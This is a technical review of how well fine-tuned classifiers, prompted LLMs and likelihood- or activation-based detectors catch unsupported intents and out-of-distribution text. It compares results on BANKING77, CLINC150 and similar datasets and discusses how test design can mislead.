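The OOD-focused hybrid detects 84.0% of the unsupported BANKING77 messages, twice as many as the baseline. But its in-distribution F1 is 89.7%, which is 3.0 points below the baseline and 3.3 below the balanced hybrid.

This ID F1 seems to cover only the supported messages, leaving out unsupported messages that a method wrongly assigns to supported intents. If it included them, the baseline's F1 over all classes would be about 92%, the average of 38 or 39 intents at 92.7% and one OOD class at 61.1%, but it is 76.7%. The F1 over all classes does count these errors, and on that measure the OOD-focused hybrid is the best method on BANKING77, with 86.3%.

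Whether a bank should use the OOD-focused prompt depends on how many of its messages are unsupported. The recall and F1 figures imply that the balanced prompt refused about 4.5% of supported messages and the OOD-focused prompt about 11.6%. If 1,000 messages arrived and half were unsupported, as in the test, switching from the balanced to the OOD-focused prompt would catch about 107 more unsupported messages but refuse about 35 more supported ones. If only 100 were unsupported, it would catch about 21 more and refuse about 64 more supported ones.

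The contrastive prompt avoids this trade-off on BANKING77. GPT-4o achieves higher OOD recall and ID F1 with it than with the balanced prompt, presumably because the counter-examples clarify the boundaries between intents.

On CLINC150, the balanced hybrid catches 96.8% of the unsupported messages, with an OOD F1 of 96.2%. The OOD-focused prompt raises recall to 99.4% but lowers ID F1 by more than five points and also lowers OOD F1. The balanced hybrid had missed only 3.2% of the unsupported messages, so most of the extra refusals were of supported messages.

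The gap between the two datasets fits the earlier comparison of single-domain and ten-domain tests. On CLINC150, the small classifier often has to suggest an intent that is plainly wrong, which GPT-4o can easily reject. On BANKING77, it suggests another banking intent, which is harder to reject. Sali and Toraman also blame misleading or overlapping labels in BANKING77.

Other studies found that the prompt's wording affects OOD detection. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 2 to give its reason before its answer, OOD recall fell from 49.5% to 42.0%. Grote and colleagues compared prompts that offer "unknown" as an answer with prompts that ask directly whether a message is an outlier. Asking directly caught more OOD messages, while offering "unknown" led to fewer false alarms.

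The hybrid also has a weakness that prompting GPT-4o with the full list of intents avoids. If the small classifier proposes the wrong supported intent, GPT-4o can reject it but can't replace it with the right one. On the insurance dataset, where the classifier had only about five training messages per intent, the best hybrid had an ID F1 of 86.4%, compared with 91.1% for GPT-4o with up to 10 examples per intent. But the contrastive hybrid caught 90.2% of the unsupported messages there, against 70.7% for GPT-4o.

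The hybrid makes the choice of language model less important. Given only the intent names from CLINC150, GPT-4o had an OOD recall of 81.3%, compared with 54.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 55.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. With the balanced hybrid, all three scored between 95.1% and 96.8%. Small models particularly need the hybrid's help. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models with up to nine billion parameters. Even with no intents withheld, none labelled more than 80% of BANKING77 messages correctly from the intent names.

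### Longer lists and broader intents

Wang and colleagues reported much weaker results in 2024. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the names of half the BANKING77 intents. It caught 22% of the unsupported messages, compared with 78% for UniNL, a small fine-tuned model that scores messages by their nearest neighbours. Sali and Toraman's zero-shot OOD F1 on BANKING77 is 38 points above ChatGPT's, although the prompts and splits differ.

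Wang and colleagues then varied the length of the list while always withholding 20 intents. ChatGPT saw five examples of each listed intent.

| Listed intents | ChatGPT, ID accuracy | ChatGPT, OOD recall | UniNL, OOD recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 89.8% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 88.3% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 | 92.0% | 47.6% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 86.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

ChatGPT's accuracy on supported messages hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the collapse in OOD recall. With 40 intents, using five examples per intent instead of one raised ID accuracy from 76.5% to 86.8% but lowered OOD recall from 45.6% to 32.8%. GPT-4o showed the same trade-off on BANKING77.

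A longer list of intents contains more near matches for an unsupported message. In one error that Wang and colleagues describe, a customer asked whether a top-up had been cancelled, and ChatGPT chose the intent for charges on top-ups by bank transfer.

Sali and Toraman repeated the test with GPT-4o. They withheld a fixed quarter of the intents and listed one third, two thirds or all of the others. As the CLINC150 list grew from 37 to 112 intents, OOD recall fell from 91.0% to 78.1% with few-shot prompts and from 97.9% to 94.9% with the balanced hybrid. F1 also fell, partly because the OOD share of test messages dropped from about half to a quarter.

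This is a much smaller decline than ChatGPT's, but CLINC150 is an easy dataset for this test, and the test was not run on BANKING77. On the insurance data, GPT-4o's few-shot recall fell from 87.9% with 17 listed intents to 63.7% with 51. The contrastive hybrid, which shows GPT-4o at most three intents at a time, stayed above 90%.

The breadth of each intent also affects OOD detection. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) describes a controlled test that began with 20 narrow kinds of shopping request, such as asking for laptops under a certain price. The researchers merged some of them into broader intents and varied how many the model had to consider. Both changes hurt OOD detection by large language models more than they hurt detection by a small fine-tuned classifier, even though breadth had little effect on the language models' accuracy on supported requests.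 A label such as "product recommendation" doesn't specify which kinds of recommendation the shop's assistant can make.

The same researchers also tested seven Claude and Mistral models on six sets of real customer messages, three of them from Amazon's own shopping services. Average OOD recall ranged from 24.6% to 64.1%. These messages are harder than CLINC150's, partly because the supported intents range from very narrow to very broad.

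Their remedy removes the fallback option. The model must first pick a supported intent, and a second step compares its internal representation of the message with its representations of that intent's training messages. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, this raised OOD recall on a fitness-supplement shop's messages from 37.6% to 78.2% but lowered accuracy on supported messages from 86.3% to 73.6%. On a gaming company's messages, recall rose from 20.5% to 95.0%, but accuracy fell from 68.9% to 41.1%, so the assistant would misclassify most of the messages it was built to handle.

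### Asking the large model only when needed

Sali and Toraman's hybrid sends every message to GPT-4o, even when the small classifier has high confidence. Arora, Jain and Merugu instead ran a small classifier several times on each message, with random parts of its network switched off, and sent the message to a large model only when the runs gave different answers. With ten runs per message and Claude 3 Haiku as the large model, this method had an average F1 of 69.6%, compared with 73.6% for Haiku alone, and its average response took 43% as long as Haiku's.

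In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to pick one of three candidate intents or answer "out of scope". A small classifier passes Llama its three most likely intents whenever the message's embedding fits the training data poorly.

Fine-tuning taught Llama to refuse without using any OOD text. Each message with a supported intent appears twice in the training data, once with the classifier's top three intents and the correct answer, and once with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope", so the same message is ID with one list and OOD with the other. On messages from the assistant at the researchers' company, fine-tuning raised OOD recall from 40.3% to 69.8% when Llama checked every message. Precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of its refusals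 were still wrong.

A separate experiment supports this kind of training. In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) trained output layers on top of the same small encoder, some with lists that lacked a correct option and some without. A "none" class trained on such lists had an FPR95 of 50.3%, compared with 84.9% for a confidence threshold on a model trained without them.

Routing can't fix the small classifier's confident errors, because those messages never reach the large model. RoBERTa makes such errors on withheld banking intents, so the risk is real. In tests by Zaera and colleagues on three public datasets, average F1 was 72.2% when only the most uncertain messages went to Llama and 76.1% when a much looser threshold sent more of them. Sending every message gave 75.7%, so the additional calls did not improve F1.

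Grote and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology measured how often language models and trained classifiers fail on the same message. They compared the majority vote of four open language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, with the majority vote of three trained classifiers. Both groups of models had only a few examples per intent.

| Outcome | Listed intents | Withheld intents |
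|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 84.6% | 19.4% |
| Only the language models correct | 8.3% | 22.6% |
| Only the trained classifiers correct | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 39.4% |

On withheld intents, the language models caught 42.0% of the messages and the classifiers 38.0%, but they often caught different ones. If their errors were independent, both would miss 36.0%, close to the actual 39.4%. Grote and colleagues did not test a system that refused whenever either group refused, but it would catch 60.6% of these messages. It would mishandle at most 15.4% of the supported messages, compared with 7.1% for the language models alone.

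### Tests of newer models

Rodrigues and Vas found that Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, compared with 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa whose training data included some out-of-scope queries. RoBERTa was more accurate on supported requests (96.0% against 89.2%) and answered in 2.4 milliseconds, while Claude took about a second. But CLINC150's out-of-scope queries do not come from withheld intents, so this result is little evidence of how well either model detects unsupported intents that closely resemble supported ones.

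Marín's comparison tests models from late 2026 on both same-domain and far-domain shift. The models must send a support ticket to one of eight or nine queues or answer "None of these". Each test has 300 cases, half of them with no correct queue. In the same-domain test, Marín created these cases by removing the ticket's own queue from the list. In the far-domain test, these cases are film reviews and newsgroup posts. "Confident errors" are the share of cases with no correct queue in which the model chose one and stated a confidence of at least 90%.

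| Model | Correct decisions, queue removed | Correct decisions, unrelated text | Confident errors, queue removed | Confident errors, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17.3% | 67.7% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.7% | 69.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 19.0% | 65.0% | 61.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.0% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 2.7% |

The number of correct decisions sets an upper limit on recall, although it includes tickets sent to the right queue as well as correct refusals. Opus 5.5 made 56 correct decisions in the first test, so it correctly refused at most 37% of the 150 tickets whose queue was missing. The two companies' models differ mainly in their stated confidence, which could serve as a warning with Claude but hardly with GPT-6.1.

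The tickets may be unusually ambiguous. Assuming Opus 5.5 refused every unrelated text in the second test, it sent only 39% of the real tickets to the queue they were labeled with. When that queue is missing, another one may be a reasonable choice, so some of the failures may be due to the labels.

Multiple-choice questions test this more cleanly, because removing the correct answer leaves only wrong ones. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), GPT-5 answered 98.3% of a set of mathematics questions correctly and abstained on 88.4% when the correct answer was removed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 96.7% and 79.3%. Newer models do not always abstain more. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that on clinical questions with the correct answer missing, GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 19.2%.

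A high abstention rate can also be misleading. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions whose correct answer was missing, but also on 63% of those whose correct answer was present. Scoring each question only by whether the model abstained would give an AUROC of about 0.56.

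## Detectors built from a large language model's likelihoods and activations

A developer who prompts GPT-4o or Claude usually gets little more than a label. An open model, which anyone can download and run, also gives access to the probability of every token and to the activations, the vectors that each layer computes. *Text-ADBench* compared prompting with detectors that use this access, using Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. On most datasets, KNN distance and one other simple detector, applied to the models' embeddings, beat a prompt that asked for an anomaly score between 0 and 1. The prompt did better when the shift was in sentiment.

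### One probability divided by another

Perplexity detects new classes poorly, partly because most words in a text have little to do with its class. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare two language models instead, the original and a copy fine-tuned on the ID texts. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{ft}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give a text, the score is

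$$
S_{\text{LR}}(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{ft}}(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{ft}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}
$$

A high score indicates in-distribution text. (The paper reports the inverse ratio, so its high scores indicate OOD text.) A token raises the score only if fine-tuning made it more probable. The base and fine-tuned models both easily predict "States" after "United", so that token has almost no effect on the score. A rare surname also has almost no effect if both models assign it the same low probability.

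The ratio also removes much of the effect of length. Suppose the original model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20. Fine-tuning on newsgroup posts raises this to 1 in 15 for each token in a 200-token post and lowers it to 1 in 25 for each token in a 20-token film-review sentence. Under the fine-tuned model, the log-likelihood is −542 for the post and −64 for the sentence, so the film review scores as much more familiar on likelihood alone. The log ratios are 58 for the post and −4.5 for the sentence, so the ratio correctly ranks the post as more familiar.

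The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best possible score is the ratio of ID to OOD probabilities, which Li and colleagues call for. The OOD distribution is unknown, so Zhang, Xiao and colleagues substitute the pre-trained model, assuming that OOD text will be ordinary human language. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that every string of characters is equally likely to appear as OOD text, which is a poor description of what people send to a classifier.

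Ren and colleagues had used a ratio of this kind on bacterial DNA, with a second model trained on corrupted sequences. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied it to requests to a digital assistant. They trained the second model on ID requests with some words replaced by random ones. They wanted this model to learn only surface features, which the division would then remove. A pre-trained language model can serve as the second model without this extra training. If the developer fine-tunes with LoRA, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues mostly did, they need to store only one model, because switching off the added matrices restores the original.

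### Perfect scores on distant datasets

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues repeated the far-domain tests of Uppaal and colleagues, with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaged over five runs:

| OOD data | Plain likelihood, AUROC | Likelihood ratio, AUROC | Likelihood ratio, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| HuffPost | 0.014 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
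| RTE | 0.063 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.1% |

Under plain likelihood, almost every SST-2 sentence scores as more familiar than almost every newsgroup post, because a shorter text has fewer probabilities to multiply. Perplexity largely avoids this length bias by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

Text length may also help the ratio. Its logarithm is a sum over tokens, so a long newsgroup post can reach a higher score than a ten-word sentence can. IMDB is a fairer test because its reviews are nearly as long as the posts, and the ratio still makes almost no errors on it. But pre-trained RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance was already near perfect on the same four pairs, so these tests are too easy to show whether a model more than 50 times larger is worth running.

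### Requests to an assistant

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also tested what they call near-OOD detection on three sets of short requests. The Mahalanobis detector in the table's last column is the only one of the three detectors that uses the intent labels. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Dataset | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Detector trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 / 16.8% | 0.994 / 2.3% | 0.998 / 0.8% |
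| SNIPS | 0.912 / 39.1% | 0.993 / 2.9% | 0.978 / 12.0% |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 / 53.8% | 0.917 / 38.4% | 0.982 / 9.2% |

Only SNIPS uses withheld classes as its out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. CLINC150 comes with its own out-of-scope queries. ROSTD has about 4,600 OOD requests, such as "fix a pot of coffee" and "when is the next episode of General Hospital". Gangal and colleagues had annotators write these requests after showing them examples of the supported intents.

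The SNIPS split is also easy. The five intents kept as ID concern playlists, music, book ratings, creative works and film screenings, while the two withheld intents concern the weather and restaurant bookings. An FPR95 of 2.9% on this split is therefore little evidence that the ratio could separate closely related intents, such as those about lost and found cards.

On CLINC150, the detector that uses labels performs far better. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that 150 classes give such a detector much more information than the five in SNIPS or the dozen or so in ROSTD. A larger language model did not make up for the missing labels. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.917 for the smaller one.

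### Misspelled spam and short questions

The ratio does worse than plain likelihood when the OOD text isn't ordinary language. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate text messages and used spam as the OOD data. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.960 and the ratio 0.866. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. If both models assign low probability to the misspellings, the division cancels the signal that would identify the spam. The ratio did better on the Enron collection of emails, with an AUROC of 0.991 compared with 0.721 for plain likelihood.

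Another problem is that the ratio can perform worse than chance on short questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used it to detect questions outside the speciality of Llama 2 models that others had fine-tuned for mathematics or law. On general reading-comprehension questions, the AUROC was 0.214 for the mathematics model and 0.246 for the law model, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Their remedy is to let the fine-tuned model answer first and then score the answer. In one example, the mathematics model treated a yes-or-no question as a calculation. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it noted that 30 of 50 states have them, worked out that this is 60%, multiplied 60% by 50 and answered "30".

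Scoring the answer alone raised AUROC to 0.638 for the mathematics model and 0.908 for the law model. Scoring the answer's probability given the question was better for mathematics (0.739) but worse than chance for law (0.392). A developer needs some OOD questions to tell which version to use.

### Following features from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson's detector uses a model's internal activations, whereas the ratio uses only its output. They work with the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The detector needs only a set of ID texts, without labels or fine-tuning.

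They start from the activation vector $h$ that a layer computes for each token. Single numbers in this vector are hard to interpret, because the model stores many concepts in overlapping combinations of them. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that rewrites the vector as a much longer list $z$, in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from that list. Training typically minimises

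$$
\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1
$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises active entries. Each entry is a *feature*, and many features match a concept that people can name, such as "terms related to business acquisitions and financial transactions". Shaheen and Mendelson use existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer.

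For each layer, the method averages each feature over all the tokens in the text and discards features that are common in every kind of text. It then keeps the ten strongest remaining features and records only which ones they are. The text becomes a sequence of ten-feature sets, one per layer.

A *Markov model* then learns which features tend to follow which. For every feature $i$ in one layer and $j$ in the next, Shaheen and Mendelson count the ID texts in which both are active, $C(i,j)$. The estimated probability of the transition is

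$$
p(j\mid i)=\frac{C(i,j)+\alpha}{N(i)+\alpha D}
$$

where $N(i)$ is the sum of $C(i,j)$ over all $j$, $D$ is the number of features, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. The transitions run through the depth of the network, not from one word to the next. The score is the average of $-\log p(j\mid i)$ over the 100 pairs between two adjacent layers and then over all the layers. A high score means OOD.

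Suppose a feature for company earnings is active in 200 ID texts, and each text has ten active features in the next layer, so $N(i)$ is 2,000. A feature for revenue figures is among those ten in 150 of the texts. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $D=16{,}000$, the transition from earnings to revenue has a probability of 0.069 and adds 2.7 to the sum before averaging. A transition from the earnings feature that never occurred adds 12.3.

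Under this smoothing, a feature that never appeared in any ID text has no counts, so each of its transitions gets a probability of $1/D$ and adds only 9.7 to the score. Oddly, an unfamiliar feature therefore raises the score less than an unfamiliar pairing of familiar features does.

The transitions carry information beyond the features themselves. In a simpler version of the detector, Shaheen and Mendelson listed the features, or sequences of features, that occurred in the ID texts and checked new texts against the list. Average AUROC was 0.845 when the list held single features and 0.916 when it held pairs from adjacent layers. Lists of three-layer sequences did no better than pairs, and two more complex sequence models did slightly worse than the Markov model.

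### Transitions against the likelihood ratio

Shaheen and Mendelson compare their detector with the likelihood ratio, computed from Gemma 2 and a fine-tuned copy. They treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is presumably the share of *ID* texts wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD texts. Each table cell gives AUROC, then FPR95. The first table uses 20 Newsgroups as the ID data.

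| OOD data | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.978 / 11.0% | 0.987 / 6.7% | 0.999 / 0.3% | 0.998 / 0.4% |
| MNLI | 0.970 / 19.8% | 0.976 / 16.3% | 0.999 / 0.3% | 0.998 / 0.3% |
| RTE | 0.985 / 3.3% | 0.988 / 4.7% | 0.999 / 0.2% | 0.999 / 0.3% |
| IMDB | 0.917 / 62.4% | 0.954 / 33.6% | 0.998 / 0.7% | 0.995 / 1.7% |

The paper names CLINC150 as a fifth far-domain set but gives no result for it. The ratio does better on the other four, by the widest margin on IMDB, which again has the longest texts. Part of the success on the other three may therefore come from their shorter texts. Averaging over tokens may also lose information in a long review. *AP-OOD* gives an example in which averages cannot separate ID from OOD sequences but a detector that uses individual tokens separates them perfectly.

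The second table covers what Shaheen and Mendelson call near-OOD. For AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes, they kept one class at a time as ID and withheld the other three. The AG News figures are averages over the four splits. The SNIPS split is the one Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used, and ROSTD and CLINC150 again include their own OOD requests.

| Dataset | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
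|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.92 / 36% | 0.85 / 47% | 0.77 / 73% | 0.75 / 75% |
| SNIPS | 0.970 / 15.3% | 0.900 / 31.5% | 0.975 / 15.3% | 0.980 / 8.7% |
| ROSTD | 0.953 / 17.6% | 0.945 / 20.7% | 0.973 / 16.9% | 0.955 / 26.0% |
| CLINC150 | 0.739 / 83.3% | 0.836 / 48.3% | 0.866 / 56.1% | 0.849 / 64.4% |

On AG News, the transitions clearly outperform the ratio. The ratio probably fails there because a model fine-tuned on AG News business stories also learns the general style of AG News stories. Dividing by the original model's likelihood removes what is probable in language as a whole, but not this style, which the original model hasn't learned. The style therefore raises the ratio for a withheld sports story as much as for a business story.

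The size of the advantage is less certain, because the ratio performed worse here than in the tests by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, where its AUROC with Llama 2 7B was 0.994 on ROSTD and 0.917 on CLINC150. Either the ratio works less well with Gemma 2 or Shaheen and Mendelson fine-tuned the model less effectively. A stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap on AG News.

Some of the remaining errors on AG News come from its labels, and any reader might make them too. When "Business" was the ID class, the "Sci/Tech" stories that the detector scored as most in-distribution included reports on Gateway's quarterly loss and Intel's profits. When "Sci/Tech" was the ID class, the "Business" stories it scored as most in-distribution included one about Microsoft's new messaging server.

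Shaheen and Mendelson also offer decoded features as evidence that such stories follow the same internal path as the ID class. But they selected the transitions with the highest $-\log p$, which are the least familiar in each story. Those transitions raised the score, so they can't explain why it was low. One transition listed for the Microsoft story leads to a feature for "electron interactions and superconductivity".

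### Features coarser than intents

The smaller 2B model fails on CLINC150. Its detector has an AUROC of 0.739, and to catch 95% of the out-of-scope queries it would have to refuse 83% of the requests that the assistant supports. The reported AUPR of 0.0127, which carries an unexplained asterisk, can't be right for the standard test set, though Shaheen and Mendelson single it out as the clearest sign of failure. That set has 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 out-of-scope queries, so even a detector that ranked every query in exactly the wrong order would score about 0.10.

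They attribute this to the features being coarser than the intents. Many of CLINC150's 150 narrow intents activate the same broad features, so supported and unsupported requests follow similar paths through the network. They cite the 9B model's better result as support, since a larger model can represent finer distinctions.

The 9B result fits this account but doesn't establish it. AUROC rose from 0.739 to 0.836 on CLINC150 but fell on the other three datasets. Both models used autoencoders with the same number of features, so the comparison didn't test the effect of adding features. A more direct test would keep the 2B model and give it an autoencoder with more features, such as the 65,000-feature one that Shaheen and Mendelson mention as future work.

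The breadth of the ID data could explain the failure equally well. The 150 intents cover ten domains, so the ID requests may make a very large number of transitions look normal. Training on the banking intents alone, with some withheld, would separate the two explanations. The detector should improve if breadth is the problem and still fail if the features are too coarse. The ratio, which uses no autoencoder, also does worse on CLINC150 than on SNIPS or ROSTD, so some of the difficulty must come from the dataset.

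### Distance to the nearest example

The LLaMA experiments of Liu, Zhan and colleagues use a model's internals more simply. Besides Mahalanobis distance, they tested a cosine detector, which scores a text by its similarity to the most similar ID example:

$$
S_{\cos}(x)=\max_{i}\ \frac{h(x)\cdot h(x_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x_i)\rVert}
$$

For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, so this detector ranks texts exactly as KNN distance does with $k=1$.

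The table gives AUROC, then FPR95 in its usual sense (the share of OOD texts accepted). In the rows with one or ten examples per class, both the fine-tuning and the detector used only those examples.

| LLaMA model | SST-2 / other datasets | 20 Newsgroups / other datasets | Banking / withheld intents | Travel / withheld intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no fine-tuning | 0.990 / 0.6% | 0.998 / 0.0% | 0.891 / 58.7% | 0.887 / 73.8% |
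| 7B, 1 example per class | 0.954 / 25.0% | 0.991 / 4.7% | 0.905 / 51.0% | 0.910 / 48.1% |
| 7B, 10 examples per class | 0.991 / 0.9% | 0.996 / 1.3% | 0.968 / 15.7% | 0.982 / 7.8% |
| 7B, all examples | 0.993 / 0.5% | 0.993 / 0.7% | 0.964 / 14.7% | 0.978 / 4.9% |
| 65B, no fine-tuning | 0.990 / 0.7% | 0.999 / 0.0% | 0.956 / 20.0% | 0.976 / 7.6% |

Fine-tuning on all the examples changes detection little on distant datasets but improves it greatly on withheld intents, as it does with Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning on ten examples per intent works almost as well as using the full data.

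Cosine distance is the best detector mainly when examples are few, though Liu, Zhan and colleagues call it the best of those they tried. With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance is no better than chance, because a single point gives no information about how a class varies. In the 7B model without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepts slightly fewer of the withheld intents than cosine distance.

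They attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's embeddings, which point in a wider range of directions. Their comparison on SST-2 supports this. Without fine-tuning, cosine distance in the larger RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.971 for Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by its normal spread. In LLaMA, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.990 and 0.991. Compressing LLaMA's weights to eight bits, a common way to save memory, lowered both to about 0.96.

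Scores based on LLaMA's output depend much more on fine-tuning. Liu, Zhan and colleagues computed MSP from the probabilities of the first token of each class name. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data, fine-tuning raised its AUROC against other datasets from 0.441 to 0.959. The initial score was low because the model had not yet learned to answer with a class name. On the withheld banking intents, AUROC rose from 0.720 to 0.936, still below the 0.964 of cosine distance.

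## How a test can mislead, and the checks that reveal it

Several of the near-perfect scores reported so far come from datasets that differ in more than subject, so a detector may succeed because of a difference that nobody meant to test.

### Length and format

Of the seven datasets tested against 20 Newsgroups, pre-trained RoBERTa made errors only on IMDB, the only one with texts about as long as the newsgroup posts. This suggests that length helped the model distinguish the other six from the newsgroup posts. Uppaal and colleagues did not vary length separately, however, and IMDB also differs from the other six in subject and style, so this is only an inference.

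There is also evidence against the length explanation. In the HuffPost test, BERT's CLS embedding missed most of the long film reviews, although the ID items were short. In the test of IMDB against the much shorter SST-2 sentences, KNN distance made far more errors than Mahalanobis distance with the same pre-trained embeddings. So even when an embedding reflects length, some scores are not very sensitive to it.

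A tester can measure how well length alone separates two datasets by running a detector that only counts words. Suppose a typical newsgroup post has 200 words, and that lengths in every dataset follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.7. When the other dataset consists of sentences with a typical length of 20 words, the word counter has an AUROC of 0.99, so a language model with the same score may be detecting only length. When it consists of reviews with a typical length of 175 words, the word counter's AUROC is 0.55.

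Length-matched sets remove this clue. The tester pairs each OOD text with an ID text of about the same length and drops any text left unpaired. If the two datasets hardly overlap in length, the tester can cut every text to its first 20 words. The tester must also cut the ID texts that the detector learns from, or the shortened ID test texts will look unfamiliar too. Cutting also removes content, so a lower score afterwards doesn't prove that the detector had relied on length.

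Differences in format can also reveal which texts are OOD. *Trust The Typical* treats safe requests to a chatbot as ID and harmful text as OOD. Its detector, T3, learns only from safe text, mostly instructions and questions written for chatbots. The harmful text comes from other datasets, several of them made up of Twitter posts. A detector could therefore do well by distinguishing Twitter posts from instructions.

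The results are consistent with that. One version of T3 has AUROCs of 0.990 to 0.994 on three Twitter datasets. On four sets of prompts phrased as requests, its AUROCs are 0.958, 0.810, 0.759 and 0.580. When the safe and harmful prompts both come from one benchmark, OR-Bench, T3 wrongly flags 25.2% of the safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones, compared with 2.0% on one of the Twitter datasets. These comparisons aren't conclusive, because harmful requests may be harder to recognise than abusive posts. T3 also did well on 46 harmful prompts disguised as students' questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, but those prompts again came from a different source than the safe ones.

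The Twitter datasets also contain harmless posts, which allow a direct check. If T3 flags them as often as the abusive posts, it is detecting tweets rather than abuse.

### Withheld classes that overlap with the kept ones

Some texts count as errors only because of how someone labelled them, as with HuffPost's overlapping "Wellness" and "Healthy Living" sections. If a share $o$ of the OOD texts can't be told apart from ID texts, then even a detector that is perfect on all the others is limited to

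$$
\text{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{o}{2},\qquad \text{FPR95}\ge 0.95\,o
$$

With a 20% overlap, the best possible AUROC is 0.90 and FPR95 is 19%. A researcher unaware of the overlap might spend months adjusting the detector to remove errors that come from the labels.

Merging similar labels before withholding any, as Baran and colleagues did with the HuffPost classes, removes the worst cases but can also make the test too easy. Merging a bank's intents for lost and found cards, for example, would remove the most useful part of the test. A reasonable rule is to merge two labels only when readers often can't decide which one applies.

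Hand-checking a sample shows how much overlap remains. Readers should see ID and OOD texts mixed together, without labels, and assign each to one of the kept classes or "none". The sample should include both flagged and accepted texts. Suppose a detector accepts 400 of 1,000 withheld texts, and the readers' choices imply that 100 of those 400 fit a kept class, as do 30 of the 600 flagged texts. The corrected error rate is 300 out of 870, or 34%, instead of 40%. If the readers had checked only accepted texts, the corrected rate would have been 300 out of 900, which is slightly too low. A sample of 100 texts is enough to reveal a serious problem, since an estimated share of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

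Neither step helps if the result depends on which classes the tester withheld, as it did on 20 Newsgroups. Repeating the test with several random splits shows how much the choice matters. The result from the worst split belongs beside the average, because an operator can't choose which new class will turn up.

### Measuring nearness

Testers usually decide by intuition which datasets are near-domain. Several existing measures could replace intuition, but they capture different properties, and researchers proposed most of them for other purposes.

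ID-OOD separability is how much larger the angle to the nearest class centre is, on average, for OOD texts than for in-distribution texts. It depends on the model as much as on the texts. For the same withheld HuffPost articles, Uppaal and colleagues measured 0.1° before fine-tuning, 7.5° after one epoch of contrastive training and 12.5° after one epoch of task-adaptive pre-training followed by ordinary training. Distance-based detectors use the same embeddings, so saying that a detector failed because separability was low nearly restates the failure. Measuring separability with an encoder that none of the tested detectors uses would give a more independent result.

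Another option is to compare the class names. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third "OOD" class made up of cups and skyscrapers, and measured the cosine similarity between BERT embeddings of the class names. The classifier put bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes. This measure takes little compute and reflects how similar the labels are in meaning. It doesn't reflect style or source, so it can't distinguish HuffPost's political stories from CNN's. It also depends on how the labels are worded. For example, "mouse" is related to both "keyboard" and "porcupine".

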